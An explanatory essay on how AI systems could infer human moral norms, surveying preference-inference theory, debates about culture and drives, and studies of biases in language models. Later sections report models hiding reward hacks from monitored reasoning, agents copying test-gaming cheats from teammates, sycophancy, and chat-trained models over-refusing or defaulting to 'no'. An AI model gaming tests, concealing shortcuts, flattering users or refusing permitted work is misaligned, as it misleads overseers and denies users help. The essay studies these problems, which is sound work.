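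Combining these kinds of evidence helps if they mislead in different ways. People probably hold a rule if they keep it when alone, enforce it when doing so is inconvenient, and still approve of it after learning the facts. Agreement among the kinds of evidence means much less if a single pressure could produce all of them. For example, villagers who fear their elders may obey them, praise them, punish those who disobey, and tell a visitor that they have thought it over and believe the elders are right.

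### Why behaviour does not separate wants from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a system able to predict everything a person would ever do still could not tell what the person wants. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and *p* is the *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, bias and confusion. The system sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*), and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

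Watching a man who always leaves the best meat for the elders cannot show what, if anything, he wants. He might want them to have it and act rationally on that wish. He might want to keep it but be so consistently irrational that he always does the opposite of what would satisfy him. Or he might want nothing and leave the meat mechanically. All three descriptions fit everything he does and predict the same behavior, however long he is watched.

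A system that cannot rule out any reward function has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Suppose a program needs 1,000 lines to reproduce everything the man does. Adding "and whatever he does is what he wants" takes perhaps one more line. A realistic account would need many more lines to specify which of his fears are exaggerated, when he is careless and by how much. The simplest accounts therefore treat him as never making a mistake or as having no wants at all.

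Simplicity cannot rule out the reversed account either. Reversing both a man's wants and the way he plans for them leaves his predicted behaviour unchanged and makes the program barely longer. A system that relied on simplicity alone would have no reason to prefer "he wants the elders to eat well" to "he wants them to go hungry and always fails".

One weakness of the argument is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, and the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. Their claim that a realistic account must be longer is also a conjecture, supported by examples such as a study in which thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the exact size of such effects, which seem to be larger for chocolate than for wine.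 This makes the conjecture plausible, but the problem of the reversed account does not depend on it.

People nevertheless infer what others want constantly, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions*, because observation alone cannot supply them. A system could assume, for example, that people usually succeed at easy, familiar tasks, that they mostly tell the truth about what they want when they have no reason to lie, or that an action is a mistake if most people who know the facts would call it one.

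Examining how a person reasons can also help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and stays in the game against Bob, who is playing with great confidence. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a computer program, her code might show whether she was calculating from the cards or from Bob's manner. Because Alice is human, an observer would normally watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards, but any conclusion from that already assumes she is trying to get what she wants.

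These assumptions are fairly modest, but they can fail in the cases that matter for moral norms. People may lie about a norm because they fear punishment, or sincerely give a reason that had no effect on what they did. Cultures also differ in how they explain the same behaviour, so people in different places will give a system different answers about which actions are mistakes.

A learning system could also assume that people get better at pursuing what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that watches someone who acts badly at first and improves with practice. It proves that for some kinds of improvement, an observer can infer the person's preferences with some guarantee of accuracy, and that for others no such guarantee is possible. The approach suits skills such as cooking, where people soon see the results.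 It suits rainmaking much less well, because practice doesn't make anyone better at it.

### When changing the circumstances helps

An observer cannot detect some false beliefs by watching alone. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a person who repeatedly chooses between options, each with a fixed probability of success. The observer sees the choices but not the results. In one version, the person always recognises a success but mistakes a fixed share of failures for successes.

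Suppose a healing rite is followed by recovery 60 per cent of the time, and a villager counts half of the failures as recoveries. To him, the rite seems to work 80 per cent of the time (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4). If he misjudges other remedies in the same way, he will make the same choices as a villager who judges accurately in a world where the remedies really work as often as the first villager believes. Biechy and colleagues prove that no method based on choices alone can do better than chance at telling the two villagers apart.

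An observer who can intervene sometimes does better. In a second version, the person has *confirmation bias* and ignores an option's failures more often the more strongly he already believes in it. If the observer makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person gives up on it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The test may not work on someone who misjudges a fixed share of results regardless of what he believes, and it would be cruel to use on people who are ill. But circumstances often change on their own, and a system can learn from what people do next.

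### Four reasons for one rule

Suppose a village reserves the best meat for its elders. The villagers may do this to show that they belong, to look respectable, because they fear the elders, or because they believe it prevents illness. A learning system new to the village gives each of these four reasons a probability of 0.25.

In public, villagers leave the meat for the elders 95 per cent of the time, whichever reason is true. After observing a thousand public meals, the system can still give each reason a probability of 0.25, because all the reasons predict this public behaviour equally well.

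Now the system learns that a hunter who was alone with a carcass, and thought nobody would find out, left the best cut for the elders. The chance of this is 0.9 if the rule is about belonging, 0.3 if it rests on fear, 0.2 if it rests on respectability and 0.9 if it is meant to avert illness. Since the four reasons started out equally probable, dividing each number by their total, 2.3, gives the new probability of each reason. Belonging and illness rise to 0.39 each, while fear falls to 0.13 and respectability to 0.09. If the hunter had eaten the meat himself, the system would have favoured respectability (0.47) and fear (0.41).

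More observations of this kind would make fear and respectability less and less likely as explanations, but only a different kind of observation could distinguish belonging from illness. Suppose a nurse convinces the villagers that the meat has no effect on illness, and another hunter, also alone, still leaves the best cut. If the rule was meant to avert illness, the chance of this happening is now only 0.1. The chances under the other explanations are unchanged.

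| Reason for the rule | Chance of complying in private | Probability afterwards | Chance of complying in private without the illness belief | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Fear of elders | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Respectability | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Averting illness | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

The system has learned more from two private acts than it could from any number of public meals. But the calculation covers only the reasons on the list. If the list had also included the villagers' pity for old people with bad teeth, and the system had expected pity to lead to private compliance as often as belonging does, the two reasons would each have ended up with a probability of 0.44. The calculation also assumes that there is only one reason, although one hunter may be both proud of the custom and a little afraid.

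The probabilities in the table are themselves normative assumptions. They presuppose that a frightened man relaxes when nobody can see him, and that someone who wants to avert illness will do what he thinks averts it. If a system took seriously the possibility that a villager always does the opposite of what he wants, it could conclude nothing from the hunters' behavior.

The villagers' reason for following the rule matters most when their situation changes. Suppose some of them move to a city, where the elders have no power over them and an AI system orders their food. If they followed the rule to belong, they will probably want the best cut for the oldest guest when people from the village eat together, and may care about it more than they did at home, but they will have no reason to serve it to elderly strangers. If they obeyed from fear, they will want to eat the meat themselves. If they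 wanted to look respectable, they will want whatever their new neighbours admire, which might be an expensive cake. Those who never met the nurse and still believe that the meat averts illness will keep sending it to an elder even when nobody knows, until a doctor persuades them that something else works better.

A system that had only imitated the village would keep reserving meat for any old person at the table, which fits none of the four reasons very well. Rawat and Rust make the same point about economic policy. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so past behaviour gives little direct evidence of how Danes would respond to a much lower one. Economists instead inferred car buyers' preferences and used those preferences to predict the effects of a change with no close precedent.

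### Pointless rules among artificial agents

Some rules may have no purpose of their own and still be useful. Köster and colleagues simulated such a case in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors* (2020). Artificial agents with no knowledge of norms gathered berries and learned from rewards. One kind of berry was poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents had trouble connecting it with the berry. They did better when eating the berry was taboo and other agents punished it, because the punishment came sooner than the harm. When a harmless berry was also made taboo, agents learned to enforce and follow the taboos faster and more reliably.

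The researchers then added a taboo on a harmless berry. The agents lost some food because of this "silly rule", yet they learned to punish violations and obey both taboos faster and more reliably, and in the middle stages of learning the group was better off. This is probably because a second taboo leads to more violations, which give the agents more practice in punishing them. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, a later version of the work, suggests that apparently pointless rules can help agents learn to follow and enforce norms in general.

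This result is a good reason not to assume that a rule about dress or diet is useless just because nobody can explain its purpose, but it gives little support for keeping any particular rule. The agents started with no experience of norms, and their advantage came while they were still learning. Adults in an established community have been enforcing rules for years and may not need the practice.

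Agents avoid both berries and punish those who eat either one, so a system that learned only from conduct and punishment could not tell that one of the taboos prevents poisoning. Similarly, a visitor to Fiji could not tell from the taboos alone which eels are toxic. The system would also need to learn what happens to agents who eat each berry.

### Learning culture without human drives

People learn their culture with bodies that feel pain and hunger, and with evolved dispositions such as love, anger and a desire for approval. AI systems have none of these unless someone builds them in or training produces something similar. Researchers disagree about whether a system could learn human morality from culture alone.

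Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, thinks a learning system could infer much of human morality from human practice. He sees human values mainly as concepts people pick up from the language and behaviour around them, only loosely connected to innate drives. This would explain why people's values are often inconsistent, why they change after a conversation or a move to another country, and why most people accepted slavery for most of history. He argues that concern for all sentient beings came more from reasoning and argument than from instinct. An AI system that learns from the same language should form similar concepts. It might even live up to them better than people do, because it would lack the drives that tempt people to break their own rules.

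Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, replies that people take up culture because innate drives make them want to, not just by learning to predict it, and that they are especially keen to copy people they admire. He points out that people do not moralise every useful practice. Almost everyone thinks it foolish to shred banknotes, but hardly anyone is as outraged by it as by an assault. He also notes that every moral movement appeals to some feeling people already have, such as compassion, indignation or spite, and that nobody campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves.

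Byrnes and Millidge agree on more than this suggests. Byrnes accepts that norms can be quite arbitrary, and thinks current language models behave acceptably mainly because they imitate people. He worries that later systems will learn more from rewards and less from imitation, or not imitate people at all. Millidge expects it to be fairly easy to give a system the right concepts, but is much less certain that training can make it pursue them. Both therefore leave open what would motivate a system to act on the values it knows. Byrnes thinks that in humans, much of this motivation comes from the desire for approval.

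The example of sociopaths partly supports Byrnes's view. They hear the same moral language as everyone else and can often say what the rules are, but seem to feel little guilt about breaking them. Exposure to a culture is evidently not enough to instill its morals in every kind of mind. The comparison is imperfect, though, because sociopaths also have selfish drives that compete with what they learn, and a system trained on text may have no such drives.

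Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superhuman AI now would be disastrous, are more pessimistic. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that empathy began as a shortcut for predicting other people. Because early humans had similar brains, they could predict each other by imagining themselves in the other's place, and they came to feel some of what they imagined. For example, people wince when they see a rock fall on someone else's toe. An AI system doesn't have a humanlike brain or body, so it has to learn to predict people in some other way, which need not involve feeling anything for them.

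They consider the cultural layer of morality just as accidental. The belief that all people are equal before God helped end slavery, and Christianity may have spread partly because that belief led Christians to send missionaries abroad. A species with different brains would have reacted differently to the same events and had a different history. They conclude that one cannot simply raise an AI like a child, because human upbringing depends on the child having a human brain.

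This is a strong argument against expecting kindness to appear spontaneously in any intelligent system. It is weaker against Millidge, who expects a system to start from a vast record of what human history produced, without having to repeat that history. A child today can similarly learn that slavery is wrong without first believing in God. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the child has a human brain, and that learning to predict kind people does not make a system kind. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how a system behaves when its training no longer rewards kindness.

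Sarma and Hay informally divide human values into three parts: values that humans share with other mammals, human thought, and several thousand years of social and cultural change. They suggest giving a value-learning system a rough model of mammalian emotions, such as attachment, playfulness, anger and fear, and letting it refine the model by studying people. Starting with this model should help the system learn from fewer examples and make fewer dangerous mistakes while learning.

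Such a model would supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs. A system that expects mammals to love their young would dismiss the idea that a devoted mother hates her children and always fails to harm them. The model would help much less in explaining what the villagers do with meat, since a social mammal with human intelligence might be motivated by belonging, fear, respectability or averting illness. A model of mammals would also include anger and territoriality, so someone would still have to decide which of these dispositions the system should act on and which it should only understand.

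Sarma and Hay also hope that a clear view of underlying values would resolve some conflicts. If one friend wants Indian food and the other Italian, the first may want spices and the second noodles, in which case Thai food would satisfy both. Some moral disagreements may be similar. Two villages that both want to protect babies might settle their quarrel over a food taboo once they knew which fish were toxic. But if an elder wants obedience and a young man wants to be free of him, no option satisfies both.

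Köster and colleagues' agents learned to respect taboos about which berries to eat, and to punish those who broke them, without feeling guilt, shame or love. But the researchers had rewarded them for punishing violations, which gave them something like a desire to punish from the start. A society of agents can evidently follow and enforce norms without human emotions or drives, provided that something else motivates its members to do so.

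## Which human moral tendencies appear in language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly from what people have written, so they are useful for studying what a learning system picks up from human practice. Researchers have found behaviour in them that resembles human group loyalty, concern for appearances and mistakes about causes, though a model can behave in these ways without having learned to do so from people.

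### Two stages of training

In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The result is a *base model*, which continues any text someone gives it. If people write more warmly about their own side than about others, a model that predicts their writing well will write that way too.

Developers then train the base model to be a useful assistant, often starting with examples of good answers. People or other AI models compare alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Li (2026) points out in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that this usually assumes a model that behaves as people prefer will also behave in line with their values. Developers may also write down principles and have an AI model judge answers against them. The model can pick up the raters' tastes from feedback and the morality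 that developers profess from the written principles.

Researchers can identify which stage produced a tendency by giving the same test to a base model and its trained version, though many studies test only the finished chatbot. The test's wording also affects the results. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold up.

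### "We" and "they"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) looked for group loyalty in 56 models in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*. They had each model write 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and used separate software to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Across the models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". For example, if 30 per cent of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 per cent of the "We are" sentences would be.

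The web pages that developers use for pretraining showed the same pattern, with corresponding figures of 68 and 69 per cent. In most of the models, the bias was statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

To test whether the text was responsible, Hu and colleagues trained several models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The odds of a positive sentence were 1.86 times as high after "We are" as after "They are" before this training, and 4.61 times as high afterwards. The odds of a negative sentence were higher after "They are", and that ratio rose from 1.82 to 6.50. The researchers then removed the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they" from the tweets and retrained a small model, GPT-2. Its bias was then similar to or lower than it had been before training on any tweets. Because changing the text changed the bias, this is strong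 evidence that models learn it from text.

Instruction training seems to reduce hostility to "they". Instruction-trained models were significantly less negative about "they" than base models of the same size, but not significantly less positive about "we". Positivity about "we" and hostility to "they" also appeared in real conversations with ChatGPT, though its users were more hostile to "they" than it was.

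The broader comparison between base models and chatbots is less reliable. Most chatbots would not continue the words "We are", so the researchers gave them a different prompt. The few models that could respond to both prompts gave mixed results.

It is also unclear how much this warm writing about "we" has to do with loyalty. One model generated the sentence "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds like a company advertising itself, and much of such writing on the web may be advertising. Writing warmly about "we" is also different from treating outsiders badly, and a model has no side until a prompt assigns it one.

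Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine language models faced dilemmas that made them choose between people with different protected attributes. All nine showed significant biases, but the openly available models had a stronger preference for marginalised groups than the others. This preference is hard to explain as a bias towards the groups that wrote most of the training text.

### Whose morality models resemble

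Learning a language evidently does not give a model the moral outlook of the people who speak it. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) used dilemmas about self-driving cars to test whether models learn moral norms from text as children learn them from their community. If they did, a model might answer like a German when asked in German and like a Japanese person when asked in Japanese. The paper reports that each model had its own biases, which changed with the language of the question and sometimes differed very strongly from human preferences.

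Many studies use surveys to find which country's people a model most resembles. Li describes work by Khan and others that identifies three assumptions behind these studies: that a model's answers stay much the same when the survey's format changes, that agreement with a culture on some issues predicts agreement on others, and that a prompt can reliably make a model answer from a particular culture's point of view. Khan and others found that the survey methods they tested did not satisfy these assumptions.

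A language model's answers can also closely match a country's by chance. Suppose researchers compare a model with 50 countries on ten yes-or-no survey questions. A model that answers at random has about a 5 per cent chance of matching a given country on at least eight questions. If the countries' answers were unrelated, it would have about a 94 per cent chance of matching at least one of them that closely. Real countries' answers are related, so the chance would be lower, but researchers would still need to check that the match holds for other questions.

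Li also cites a study by Rozen and others in which models showed a coherent set of values only when the prompt described a person for them to imitate. The survey may therefore measure how well a model can play a character more than any values it has in other conversations.

### Answers that make a good impression

People often give the answers they think are respectable, and models do something similar on personality tests. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. They varied how many questions a model saw at once and started a new session for each batch, so the model couldn't see questions from earlier batches.

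GPT-4's average score for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative feelings and stress, fell from 2.87 when it received one question at a time to 2.02 when it received 20. Its scores for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness all rose. The average shift was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. With ten questions at a time instead of one, the shift was 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

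Salecha and colleagues think that the models respond to signs that someone is evaluating them. After five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90 per cent of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey made its answers more socially desirable, even when it was given only one question.

When the researchers reworded the items so that agreeing meant having less of a trait, GPT-4's shift fell from 1.22 standard deviations to 0.54, which suggests that part of the shift came from a tendency to agree. Several of GPT-4's scores were also close to the midpoint when it saw one question at a time, so the context of other questions may have made its answers less noncommittal. But neither explanation easily accounts for all of the remaining shift, which was towards the more desirable answer on every trait.

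The study did not include base models, so it cannot show where the tendency comes from. People who discuss personality tests online may present themselves favourably, and a model could learn this from their writing. Raters may also prefer a chatbot that sounds calm and friendly.

*The Personality Trap* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over whether such questionnaires are a valid way to assess models. One response is to make it harder for a model to look good by choosing the most desirable answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) pairs 60 statements about different traits so that the two in each pair are about equally desirable, and the model has to choose between them.

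*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of this research, describes a study in which models avoided reporting less desirable values, such as hedonism, when asked directly but expressed them in answers about particular situations. This resembles the gap between the morals people profess and how they behave. But both sets of answers were only text, so the study does not show what the models would do when carrying out a task.

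### Shortcuts that a model does not mention

A small training run at Google, which was not part of any released model, provides evidence about what a model does as well as what it writes. Many models write out their reasoning before answering. Developers sometimes find that a model has learned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In this run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

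Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

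In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty, rather than anything in the pretraining text, probably caused the change.

Training made penalised reasoning less likely, and the model could avoid the penalty as effectively by not mentioning a shortcut as by not taking one, so it need not have intended to deceive anyone. Preference falsification similarly hides how many people doubt a norm. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the training run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

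Other experiments suggest that this was not an isolated case. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which models under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid their intention. In another experiment, researchers penalised only the model's final actions, and it still learned to conceal its cheating, including on new tasks.

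### What feedback rewards

Vaid notes that language models tend to agree with users' views because developers train them to produce work that evaluators prefer. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*. Evaluators might prefer honest answers, but they might also prefer answers that agree with them.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two answers 60 per cent of the time. A common method represents this as a difference in reward of *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If training fully optimised that reward, it would change the model's odds of agreeing as follows:

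new odds = old odds × exp(*d*/β).

β measures how strongly the developers keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. If the model originally agreed half the time and β is 1, it will agree 60 per cent of the time, as often as the raters preferred. If β is 0.1, it will agree about 98 per cent of the time. Real training only approximates this formula, but the calculation shows how a model can have a much stronger tendency than the people who trained it.

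Something like this may have happened with *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four 2025 studies in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared the moral decisions of people and models. In the first, they gave 13 moral dilemmas and nine cooperation problems to 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. In the moral dilemmas, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

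The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, then contradict itself by answering no when asked whether to stay on the call instead. People did not show this pattern. Both biases persisted in the models when the researchers reworded the dilemmas for a second study and used everyday conflicts from an online forum in a third.

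The fourth study compared versions of one model, Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had strong omission and "no" biases. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Training for chat is therefore a more likely cause of the chatbot's omission bias than human writing, even though people have some omission bias too. Maier blames efforts to make models behave as the company and its users think a good chatbot should.

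This is better evidence about the origin of a moral tendency than most studies of finished chatbots provide, but it comes from a single family of models and does not identify which part of the chat training was responsible. Raters may have rewarded caution, or the developers may have included too many examples in which refusing a request was the right response.

In the cooperation problems, the models were more willing than people to endorse generous choices, such as donating money. This could result from training them to be helpful and harmless. Their answers are weak evidence of generosity because the models had no money to lose.

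More recent research suggests that omission bias persists but is smaller in larger models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend is ready to kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. The friend will do it only if you say so in the first version, and unless you object in the second. Someone who does nothing in both versions leaves the deer to suffer in the first and lets it die in the second, so they cannot be acting on a settled view about what should happen to it.

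| Model | Inaction in both versions (%) | Action in both versions (%) | Same outcome in both versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 27.4 | 8.4 | 64.2 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 16.5 | 1.4 | 82.1 |
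| GPT-4o mini | 45.0 | 2.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |

In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model chose inaction in both versions less often than the smaller one. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions least often, but it had the opposite bias and chose to act in both versions of nearly a quarter of the dilemmas. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias, though it sometimes made them more likely to act in both versions.

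These percentages probably overstate how often omission bias would affect ordinary advice. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which AI versions of five moral philosophies disagreed. The models averaged 30 per cent inaction on these, compared with 17 per cent on a random selection from the larger set. In both versions of every dilemma, "no" meant doing nothing, so a model that always answered "no" would appear to have an extreme omission bias. The test therefore cannot separate omission bias from a bias towards answering "no", a distinction made by Cheung, Maier and Lieder.

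In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally refused to answer moral dilemmas on the grounds that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then asked them again to pick one of the options. An answer obtained this way may not show what the model would have told a user who accepted the refusal.

### Seeing causes that are not there

The villagers who credited a useless rite with curing a fever could have avoided the mistake by comparing recovery rates with and without the rite. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make this comparison, using 1,000 cases in which the same proportion of patients recovered with a treatment as without it. Each case listed between 20 and 100 patients, and the models rated the treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective), with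 50 meaning "quite effective".

The average rating was 76 for GPT-4o mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o mini never gave the correct answer of 0, while Claude gave it in 4.6 per cent of cases and Gemini in 20.5 per cent.

Some cases involved real drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, but prior knowledge of these drugs cannot explain the overall result, because the models rated invented treatments for invented diseases at least as highly. A better alternative explanation is that models avoid the ends of a scale. Any rating above 0 counted as an error, so a model that was merely reluctant to give extreme answers would appear to see a causal link in every case. The prompt also told the model that it was a doctor specialising in the disease, which may have encouraged it to expect some benefit.

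An average of 76 is too high to be explained by caution about extreme answers alone, so GPT-4o mini clearly judged the evidence badly. But it may not have made the same mistake people make. Carro and colleagues had no human participants for comparison and did not test base models. They also note that people usually form such illusions through direct experience, while a model receives the whole list at once.

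A more informative test would vary how many patients took the treatment while keeping the recovery rate the same. Someone who counts only recoveries after treatment, as the villagers did, should rate a useless treatment more highly when more people take it. If a model's ratings rose in the same way, that would be better evidence of a human-like mistake. The three models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, which may not make such errors.

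### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they can learn from each other as well as from people. Vaid ran 17 experiments on how cheating spreads in such teams, using 20,111 agents, each a separate session with a model. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions told them not to bypass the tests, but to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could cheat by writing a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

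Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

People also break rules more readily after seeing someone else do so and get approval. Vaid considers whether the agents behaved as they did because they treated acceptance as permission or simply because the record showed them a method that worked.

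The evidence suggests that agents were influenced both by seeing a method they could copy and by signs that cheating was permitted. When agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent, although the method was still there to copy. Permission also had an effect when there was nothing to copy. When agents working alone were told in one sentence that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did so. But 68 per cent is still a high rate for a cheat that carried a penalty. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record also cheated.

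Agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were copying a cheat because the team had accepted it. Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the labels, because models, like people, can give reasons that leave out the real causes of what they did.

The agents did not seem to internalise cheating in the way people internalise norms. Of the agents who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32 per cent of agents who had not seen one. But when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent, close to the rate without exposure. The experiments did not change the models themselves, so the tendency depended mainly on what was in the conversation.

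Cheating could still spread widely while the agents worked on the same problem. Vaid placed one agent that always cheated in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 per cent in the next round to 30 per cent three rounds after that. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. In smaller teams, warnings worked much better if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied an accepted one.

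Some models copied cheating much more readily than others. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may partly explain this, but the ranking could change with the task. In another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

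The experiments did not compare base models with versions given further training, so they cannot show whether the agents learned to follow their group from human writing or from the later training. A simpler possibility is that language models readily continue any pattern in the text they are given, including cheating.

Influence between agents is harder to establish outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that took up exploits from a shared message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it may mainly have encouraged agents that would have misbehaved anyway. Vaid avoided this problem in most of the experiments by choosing which agents would see a cheat.

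## Whether a value's origin should decide if AI learns it

Developers who find a human tendency in a language model have to decide whether to keep it. Hardly anyone wants a chatbot that overrates useless medicines, but people disagree about whether it should value loyalty, obedience or revenge. One way to decide is to ask where a value came from. If people condemn something only because condemning it helped their ancestors have more children, or helped a chief stay in power, perhaps an AI system should not learn to condemn it.

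### The debunking argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *evolutionary debunking*. In its simplest form it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection explains why people hold their moral beliefs.
2. Natural selection favours beliefs that help people survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true.
3. Therefore, people's moral beliefs lack support.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate the reasoning with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. One species of baobab does grow wild in Australia, so the pill would have given you a true belief, but you would have to look it up to find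 that out.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) directs the argument at realists, who think some claims about value are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. Selection has strongly influenced what people value, for example by making most parents care about their children. Realists have to explain how this influence relates to the truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for people's values to be anywhere near correct. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

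Realists could say instead that selection favoured ancestors who recognised moral truths. But a simpler explanation is that parents who cared for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not they had a duty to care. Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on people's attitudes, as good manners do. If so, there is no independent truth for evolution to lead people away from.

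Joyce's version concerns the capacity to make moral judgements, whatever their content. Cooperation benefits people in the long run, but cheating is often tempting, and someone who thinks cheating is wrong, rather than just unwise, can resist it more easily. Joyce argues that this is why natural selection favoured the capacity. His explanation would work equally well if nothing were right or wrong, so he concludes that people have no good grounds for believing that anything is.

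Realists can reply that selection may have led people to some moral truths by luck. If pain really is bad, animals that evolved to dislike it ended up with the right attitude, even though selection favoured that dislike only because pain usually signals injury. But this reply assumes a moral claim, that pain is bad, in order to show that people's moral judgments can be trusted.

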